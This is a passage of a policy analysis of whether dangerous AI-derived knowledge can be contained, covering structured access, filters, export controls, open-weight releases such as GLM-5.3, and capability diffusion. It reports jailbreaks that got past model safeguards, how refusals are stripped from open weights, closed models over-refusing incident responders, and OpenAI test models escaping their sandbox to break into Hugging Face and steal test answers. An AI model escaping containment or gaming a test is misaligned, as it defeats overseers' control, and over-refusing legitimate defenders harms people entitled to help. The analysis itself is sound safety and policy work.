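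The premise is less accurate about abilities, because developers learn from one another. Some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (*distillation*). If a developer limits what a strong model will answer, weaker models that would have learned from those answers may improve more slowly. Models can also build on published work. If OpenAI had kept its October manuscripts to itself, other companies' models would have had 722 fewer documents to build on. Restricting the leading model can therefore delay when an unrestricted model crosses the threshold.

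This effect occurs only while the weaker model still needs help. When another developer tightens its rules, that doesn't reduce the capabilities of a model that has already crossed the threshold, or of a copy on somebody's own computer. The second premise is almost exactly true of the models that matter today, but too strong for those still in development.

### Whether somebody would find the unrestricted model

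According to the third premise, someone who wants R will find and use the least restricted capable model. But a particular person may fail, because they have to know which model is good enough, be able to run it, pay for the computing, and recognise and understand the answer, all without getting caught.

Lack of skill may be the biggest obstacle. Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that the first version of OpenAI's ETH proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. A person who receives something like that has R but can't use it. They can ask the model to explain it, and models are often good at explaining, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the explanation is wrong.

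Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because people can rent it for only as long as the work takes. The expense deters casual users more than serious ones. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the 14 million tokens Anthropic's model used to find its algorithm would cost $280. If the model solves only one problem in ten and failed runs cost the same, each solution costs $2,800. The most demanding projects cost far more, which a government could afford but a small group might not.

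Fear of detection, by contrast, affects which model people choose. A developer that runs a service can record every question, so someone with bad intentions has reason to avoid the service. If they run a downloaded model on their own machine, no developer can see what they ask. Renting chips creates a billing record, usually with a name, but that record may not show what the customer was doing. Fear of detection may deter some people altogether, but those who carry on will tend to move to the least supervised model, as the premise predicts.

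However, the premise requires only one person to succeed and then misuse R or pass it on. Suppose each person who wants R has a half-percent chance of overcoming all these obstacles, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 percent. With a thousand, it is above 99 percent. So the third premise is close to certain for a result that many people want, such as a cheap way of breaking into bank accounts. It is much less certain for a result that interests only a few, unless one of them is a government with its own experts and computers.

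It also leaves out that containment can fail without anybody looking for R. A researcher may rederive R while working on something else, fail to see the danger and publish it. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in one night. Any dangerous result among them would have stayed secret only if somebody had recognised it before the release, and the people best placed to recognise a withheld result are usually the few who already know it.

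### Not permanent, short or worthless

Later sections examine the evidence for the fourth premise, which comes from open-weight releases and the speed at which AI abilities spread. The premise's wording matters because "exists" and "will exist" support different conclusions. People use the weakest-link argument to support at least three conclusions.

The most modest conclusion is that containment is not permanent. This follows if an unrestricted capable model will exist at some time and somebody will still want R then. The argument supports this conclusion well. However, it doesn't count against a policy that aims to keep R secret for ten years, because that policy succeeds even if R gets out afterwards.

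A stronger conclusion is that containment will be short. None of the four premises contains a date, so this conclusion does not follow from them without measurements of how quickly abilities spread. If an unrestricted capable model appears in three years and somebody takes another year to get R from it and misuse it, containment lasts four years. Whether that is short depends on what people need the time for. Four years may be plenty for repairing a flaw in software that updates itself, but far too little for replacing equipment built to last for decades.

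The strongest conclusion is that restricting the other models is worthless. This is true only if the restrictions make no useful difference to when R gets out, how many people get it or how much it costs them. That requires an unrestricted model that is about as good, cheap and easy to use as the others would be without restrictions. Otherwise the restrictions still delay R or keep some people from getting it, and one would have to show that neither benefit justifies the restrictions.

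"It will get out anyway" is a claim about whether containment can last, which is the first conclusion, but people often use it to argue for the third, that nothing should be done.

### Three imagined worlds

The table compares the conclusions in three simple imagined worlds, assuming in each that R can be rederived by reasoning alone.

| World | Is containment impermanent? | Is it short? | Are the restrictions worthless? |
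|---|---|---|---|
| One developer has the only capable model and restricts it | Only if rivals catch up or its controls eventually fail | Not on present facts | No |
| Many developers restrict their models, but one unrestricted model is just below the threshold | Yes, unless that model could never reach R | Probably | No |
| A well-meaning group has the only unrestricted capable model | Probably, through theft, error or publication | It depends on the group's security and judgement | No |

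In the first world the fourth premise is false for now. Every route to R through AI runs through one developer, so that developer's restriction is enough to block them all. Containment could last a long time if the developer is careful and nobody else catches up. But this world may end without anyone noticing, because a developer that has just made a discovery cannot see what is happening inside its competitors. When Anthropic's model found its algorithm on 16 October, the company might have supposed that it alone had one, but OpenAI's model found its own the same day.

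Under a strict reading of the formula, R is contained in the second world, because the only unrestricted model is below the threshold and does not count. But the threshold changes with compute. Suppose the model succeeds in 0.1 percent of attempts, and the people looking for R make 100 attempts in total in the first year, which gives them about a 10 percent chance of finding it. If computing gets cheaper and the number of attempts triples every year, the chance that someone has found R reaches 33 percent after two years, 73 percent after three and 98 percent after four.

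Containment in this world is therefore likely to fail within a few years, even if nobody releases a better model. Yet restricting the stronger models has made a large difference. If one of them were open to everybody and succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, the same 100 attempts would almost certainly have produced R in the first year. The outcome would be better still if the unrestricted model lacked some essential idea and could never reach R, and worse if the people looking for R received a good hint.

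"Unrestricted" can describe what a model will answer or who can use it. In the third world, the group's model will answer any question, but only the group can ask. By the scoring rule in the previous section, this model may score nearly 1 even though it has no refusals or filters, because outsiders cannot reach it. In the fourth premise, "unrestricted" has to mean that people who would misuse R can reach the model. The group's model meets that description only if one of those people gains access to it.

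Containment could eventually fail even if the group has good intentions. A thief could copy the weights, a member could leave with them, or the group could need money and sell access. The group might also publish R in good faith, because it doesn't recognise the danger or because one member thinks the benefits are greater. That would break containment even if no outsider ever used the model.

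## Structured access: control over who may use a model

Structured access is meant to keep a model useful to the public while denying its dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. The name comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). At the time, AI researchers who worried about misuse mostly debated which models, code and papers to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane argued that partial publication works badly for a technology with both good and bad uses, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to misuse it.

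One of his examples is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Whatever a developer chooses to publish, it cannot take the information back, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

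Under Shevlane's alternative, a developer lets people use a model without giving them the model file. This requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since either would let them bypass the use controls.

Structured access suits some dangers better than others. Somebody who uses a model to break into computers usually needs it again for the next target, so cutting them off prevents further harm. But somebody who wants a dangerous result such as R needs only one answer. Once an approved user has R, it is a document like any other, and both drawbacks of publication apply again. A service meant to contain R must therefore never give it to the wrong person.

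### The steps of controlled access

Structured access depends on the developer keeping the weights on its own servers, which requires good computer security and honest staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company encrypted the saved copies of that model and tightened access to them. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical". Developers can also try to lock a model that runs on the user's machine, for instance by making the weights work only with a secret key, but Shevlane calls controlling software on other people's computers "an uphill struggle".

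Next, the developer checks who the customer is. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the procedure for companies that want fewer refusals on cybersecurity work. The company fills in a form, an outside firm called Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable. After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular staff or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most permissive models, OpenAI by default also accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list. These checks depend on genuine documents and on employees who guard their logins. They can verify a customer's identity much more easily than its intentions.

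The developer can then sort customers into tiers and give more freedom to those it trusts more. To do this well, it has to know which abilities each kind of work needs. Legitimate users will go elsewhere if their tier is too strict, but a tier that is too generous gives more people access to the model than necessary.

Each request then has to pass the filters. The filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. When one of them flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

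The rarer misuse is, the more legitimate users that choice affects for each malicious one. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the filters catch it but flag 5 percent of all sessions. Of the 500 sessions they flag, 499 are legitimate. A filter has only the conversation to work from, and a security engineer and a criminal may type the same words. This is the main reason for combining filters with identity checks.

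Logging helps detect attacks spread over many requests, which no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records help it find these attacks and new *jailbreaks*, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Logging works only if a person or another AI system examines the records in time, and customers give up some privacy.

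Suspension makes the filters more effective by limiting how many times someone can try to get past them. If a filter stops 99 percent of independent attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and making all 100 would take 20 accounts. The effectiveness of suspension therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which in turn depends on identity checks.

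Finally, the developer can withdraw an ability or a whole model from everyone, though this works only if nobody else has a copy of the model. OpenAI has announced that it will remove a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier permissive model, from its developer service on 1 February 2027.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on a different computer and avoid the identity checks, access tiers, filters, logs and suspensions, which all run on the developer's servers. Refusals trained into the model remain in the stolen copy, but the thief can train them away.

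### One model in several versions

By 2026 developers were selling the public a heavily restricted version of a model and giving vetted users a less restricted one. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general sale with all its filters, which also detect attempts at distillation. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filters.

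Splitting the model this way lets each group get only the abilities it needs. The public and restricted products differ mostly in the software around the model, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights behind Mythos 5.

OpenAI has trained some separate models for vetted users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing to help with hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. In the company's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of how to exploit a published software flaw, but the same model wrote one for a vetted user. When the next request was to run the attack against a live server, GPT-5.5 refused even for the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried it out on a test machine.

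In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The table gives the rules for four models as of late November, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
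| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red, so a freelance security researcher normally cannot get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, even with good reasons. Approved organisations may use the access only for internal security work and may not resell it or pass it on to customers.

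A model sold in several versions contains dangerous knowledge only as well as the least restricted version that someone with bad intentions can reach. Each new approved organisation adds staff who could misuse their access or lose control of an account. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so within the year would be 87 percent. The real figure may be much lower, and an outsider who got in would still face the remaining safeguards and have their activity logged. But the risk gives developers a reason to offer the least restricted version to few organisations, even though that excludes people who would use it well.

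### The export order of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government tested how precisely Anthropic could control access to them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and also covered the company's own foreign employees.

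The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A business check like OpenAI's would not have helped, because a verified American company can employ people of any nationality. A service can enforce a rule only if it has collected the information the rule depends on, and nobody had previously had much reason to collect users' nationality.

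The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompting, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but if they are right, people could still use other models to find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit despite the order.

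The two sides settled on a narrow technical fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* calls the episode an 18-day standoff. Anthropic also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

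Meanwhile, the Chinese company Z.ai had released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026), Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also dates the open-weight release to 16 June. The licence lets anyone use and modify the model, which has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes.

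In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say the release came the day after the order and call it a deliberate response. The order may have affected the timing or the marketing, but Z.ai can hardly have trained so large a model in four days. They also argue more broadly that foreign customers learn from sudden denials not to depend on American models and turn to open-weight ones. That is plausible, but the growth they cite in the use of Chinese open-weight models began in late 2024, so it cannot show what effect the June order had.

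GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for the models Anthropic had switched off. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, released in February 2026. But Opus 4.6 was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. Although those tests did not include GLM-5.2, anyone who downloaded it could probably have used it to reproduce the exploit, and no government could have switched it off.

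The episode also bears on an older objection to structured access, that it gives developers too much power over who may use an important technology. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He added that open release lets people use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. In June a government overruled a developer in a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process defined by law. Structured access makes such decisions enforceable regardless of who makes them or how well they are reasoned.

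### Hugging Face and the cost of refusal

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the company behind the model library. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what had happened, the security team wanted to use AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events.

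The team first tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this was because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says the work would usually have taken days.

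The refusals do not seem to have hindered Hugging Face much, but only because it had an open-weight model to fall back on and the hardware and skill to run it, which a smaller company might have lacked. Running the model in-house also meant that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company, which would have been a reason to choose GLM-5.2 even without the refusals. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

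The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and without the filters it uses for customers. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around the test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. No customer had misused a model. Structured access applies to outside users, and a developer may internally run a less restricted version of a model than it gives to any of them.

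OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. Hugging Face's work was already legitimate before the incident, but it was not in the programme when it needed help. Vetting takes time, and an organisation may not know it needs special access until an attack is under way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

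### What control over one model secures

A developer that keeps its weights secure, vets its users and monitors their use can make it very unlikely that an outsider gets R from its model. This raises r_i for that model but has no effect on models that other people hold.

The effect of the controls therefore depends on what else is available. For the flaws in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable 5 made little or no difference, because at least eight other models could write the same exploit.

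Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is developing a proposal for judging jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do. By that measure, even if Fable 5 stays the same, a jailbreak of it that is serious today will become less serious as other models catch up, and the safeguards that prevent it will lose value at the same rate.

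## Open-weight models: why a restriction cannot be added after release

Some of the models that catch up are open-weight, and nobody can restrict those once people have downloaded them. The developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't affect someone who runs a downloaded model, just as they don't affect someone who steals the weights. A developer that publishes weights therefore immediately gives up almost every control described in the previous section.

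A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the chance to repair the safeguards on copies already released. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for hacking ability, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that closed developers can keep improving their safeguards as weaknesses emerge. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for instance, covered every user from the day the model returned. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too, but users have to choose to install it. People install ordinary security updates because the flaw puts them at risk, whereas someone who wants a dangerous result gains from the flaw and will keep the old copy.

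AISI notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer can slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can draw users away by releasing a safer replacement. Neither step affects the copies people already have. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, shows 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions of the model. Many of those downloads are probably automated or repeated, but people can make more copies from any one that survives.

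In the formula for containment, publishing a capable model's weights can reduce its r_i to almost zero, and the developer can't raise it again. A model below the capability threshold at release may cross it later as computing gets cheaper, or as people write better tools for it or train it further. Before publishing, a developer therefore has to judge what people will be able to do with the model in five years, which no test on release day can measure. If it is unsure, it can keep the model closed and publish later.

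### What a developer can build in beforehand

Some safeguards are part of the model and are copied along with its weights. Refusals are the most common, but anyone who has the weights can remove refusals quickly and cheaply. NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

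A more promising approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents with little computation, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. Afterwards, to simulate an attack, they trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over as many as 10,000 steps.

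The filtered models resisted this far better than models with defences added after training. AISI describes filtering as more than ten times as effective, without significantly reducing performance. It also reports that Anthropic found similar results in its own filtering work. An attacker can presumably still put the knowledge back with enough text and computing power, but someone who has collected that much text about biological threats may not need the model's help to learn from it.

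These models were about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and filtering is harder to do well on the data that large commercial models need. Filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data. According to AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering some harmful content, but have not published how well their methods work.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a limit that matters a great deal for rederivation. Their filtered models lacked certain dangerous facts, but could still reason about those facts when somebody supplied them in the question, for instance through a search tool.

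A filter can keep a model from working out a withheld result only if it catches the public facts that lead to it, which is harder when those facts are common. Suppose a filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each document that mentions a fact, independently of the others. If only three documents mention it, the filter has a 97 percent chance of catching all three. If a thousand do, about ten will get through. The facts behind Strassen's method are the ordinary rules of algebra, which appear many thousands of times in any large collection of text.

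Reasoning ability is even harder to filter out. A model acquires it from code, mathematics and argument of every kind, so there is no particular set of documents to remove. Zhao and colleagues trained models to stop recalling Dijkstra's method, but the models could still work it out again. Filtering therefore protects best when a result depends on many obscure details, as it often does in laboratory work, and least when a capable reasoner can reach the result from textbooks.

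AISI also recommends that, before release, testers with full access to the weights modify the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. These audits don't restrict the model, but they help the developer decide whether to publish it. A developer can also release in stages, serving the model from its own machines and watching how people use it before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3.

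### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The closest real test of the weakest-link argument began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and instead set up Project Glasswing for defensive use (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. They explain that the company expected other models to gain this ability and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start.

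Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model, but Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

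*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are only reliable on machines that Z.ai controls. When the company published the weights on 28 August, the trained refusals were the only one of these protections included in every copy.

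*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay did give Z.ai's security partners two weeks with the model before everyone else could download it.

### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with its predecessor and with leading closed models on three hacking tests:

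| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent of 1,507 tasks | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, average score on 41 tasks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Reports differ on which Claude model GLM-5.3 beat on CyberGym. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) names Mythos 5, while Axios names Fable 5. The model card lists "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", which presumably means that flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. If so, Z.ai compared its model with a product whose filters were on, and the underlying model, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, might score higher without them. Either way, the lead is about 11 tasks out of 1,507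 in a single run, which chance could easily produce.

CyberGym also measures less than its headline scores suggest. It mainly tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw from a description, which is easier than finding a new one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that when CyberGym's researchers looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only 9 confirmed flaws after manual review. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are better measures of the danger because they test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on both but remained well behind the closed models.

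Outside testers broadly agree. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed 3 of them at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

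GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its gains came from *post-training*, in which a developer uses practice and feedback to improve a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai was probably surprised only by how quickly it improved.

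GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough computing power and skill could have trained them further in the same direction. Few groups could match Z.ai's training environments, but a test of GLM-5.2 on its release day would have badly underestimated what its base model could be trained to do within two months. Developers who filter training data also have to monitor what a model practises, because practice can give it an ability that no document in its original training data describes.

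### Anthropic's analysis, and what the case tests

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, simple attacks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious users, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

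Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think Chinese open-weight models are unsafe. The outside tests support Anthropic's claims about the ability of Z.ai's model, but its comparison of safeguards is harder to weigh because some of the difference comes from how each company distributes its model. Z.ai could have trained its model to refuse more reliably, but it could not have applied Anthropic's server-side filters and monitoring to downloaded copies, or closed the account of someone who kept trying. At the lowest success rate in Anthropic's range, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 95 percent of the time. Stronger refusals might have put off casual users, but anyone able to modify the weights could have removed those refusals.

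The case fits the second and fourth premises well. Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, but it could not control who used GLM-5.3, a model with the same kind of ability that was free to download 143 days after the April announcement. In July, AISI had said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By the end of August, one had at least partly matched it.

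Defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The details of such a flaw are dangerous until someone repairs it. Even if they are withheld, another capable model may be able to work them out from the program itself. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, including one in code written 40 years ago. It is unclear how many of these Mythos Preview had already found.

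But this evidence has limits. Fasano and colleagues describe both models as strong at building complete attacks, but that doesn't mean they are equally strong, and by Z.ai's scores, GLM-5.3 is well behind the closed models that followed Mythos Preview. Hacking ability is also closely related to programming ability, which every AI company wants to sell, so rivals were always likely to develop it. An ability with no commercial use might spread more slowly. The case also provides little evidence about the third premise, because a model's capability doesn't show how many people have used it to cause harm.

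### The hardware GLM-5.3 needs

GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, about 1,500 gigabytes at full precision. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists compressed versions as small as 217 gigabytes, though the smallest is noticeably worse. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could just about load a 467-gigabyte version. Most individuals won't buy one, but a criminal group could, and anyone can rent a larger machine.

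Cornelißen argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines imply, since anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and information allow. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but a commercial model belongs in the comparison only for the tasks it will do. Its filters block some requests, and its provider keeps records of what users ask. Cornelißen himself notes that no provider can block a model people host themselves.

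Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss a gradual build-up. If each of ten successive releases is only slightly more capable than the one before, every developer can truthfully say its model added little, yet the tenth may be far above a threshold that the first did not reach. GLM-5.3 was a larger step than these small increments, at least on the exploitation tests.

### What open weights are good for

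The best-supported benefit of open-weight models is private use. A hospital, bank or government office can run one without sending its data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. It can also keep using the same version for years because no provider can change or retire it, a reliability that is easy to appreciate after the export order of June.

Security teams benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in after closed models refused, and Cornelißen mentions an open-source programmer whose commercial model would not analyse a flaw in the programmer's own software. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could let companies scan their systems for hidden bugs more cheaply. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 with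 GLM-5.2. Attackers also pay less, so the lower price alone doesn't favour either side.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who study a model's internals need to examine and alter its parameters, which they can't do through a service that only returns text. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open-weight models for some of its work. *Deep Ignorance* also depended on full access, because the researchers had to train their models further to test how well the filtering held up.

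Open weights also make power less concentrated, which answers the objection that structured access leaves too much of it with developers. Published weights let others build competing services and check what developers say about their models. The effect is partial because only wealthy companies can train a model like GLM-5.3. Under Z.ai's licence, companies that sell access to AI models and take in more than $10 billion over twelve months must also pass Z.ai's own security review before they use the model commercially.

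A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing computers, to prepare for a world where everybody has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. This is a reasonable plan for hacking, because owners can repair software. It helps much less when the only protection against a dangerous result is that few people know it.

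These benefits depend on releases being permanent, which also makes a bad release impossible to undo. A hospital can rely on its copy because nobody can take it away, but nobody can take a copy away from someone using it to look for R either. AISI therefore lists keeping high-risk systems closed as one measure, which would still let developers publish the many models that pose little danger. To follow that advice, a developer has to recognise a high-risk model before releasing it. Z.ai recognised the danger in GLM-5.3 but published the weights two weeks later.

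## How AI capability spreads, and how quickly

*Capability diffusion* is the spread of an AI ability from the few who had it first to many others. It happens as other developers learn to train equally able models, and it speeds up sharply when one of them publishes the weights. GLM-5.3 was free to download 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Without an interval like this, the weakest-link argument can't support any claim about how long containment lasts.

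### The access effect and the performance effect

Training a model to a given standard costs less every year because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) analyse who benefits in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training, which buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on chip technology. The resulting AI model's performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions rise over time.

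Reaching a given level of AI performance costs less each year, so more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The same amount of money also buys better performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*, and this helps the richest developers as much as anyone. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new ability first, with everyone else following later.

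Containment is easier in one respect if a dangerous ability needs a very capable model. The ability should then appear first at one of a few large companies, which can test for it and warn others.

But the lead matters less when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since, so smaller developers could catch up. Deriving R also has a ceiling, because once a model can produce R, a better model can only produce it more cheaply or more reliably. The leader's advantage in other tasks doesn't keep R secret.

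### How long until a smaller budget is enough

Suppose training a model that can derive R costs C0 today, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it is C0/g^t. A developer with a budget of B can afford it when C0/g^T = B, which gives

T = ln(C0/B) / ln(g).

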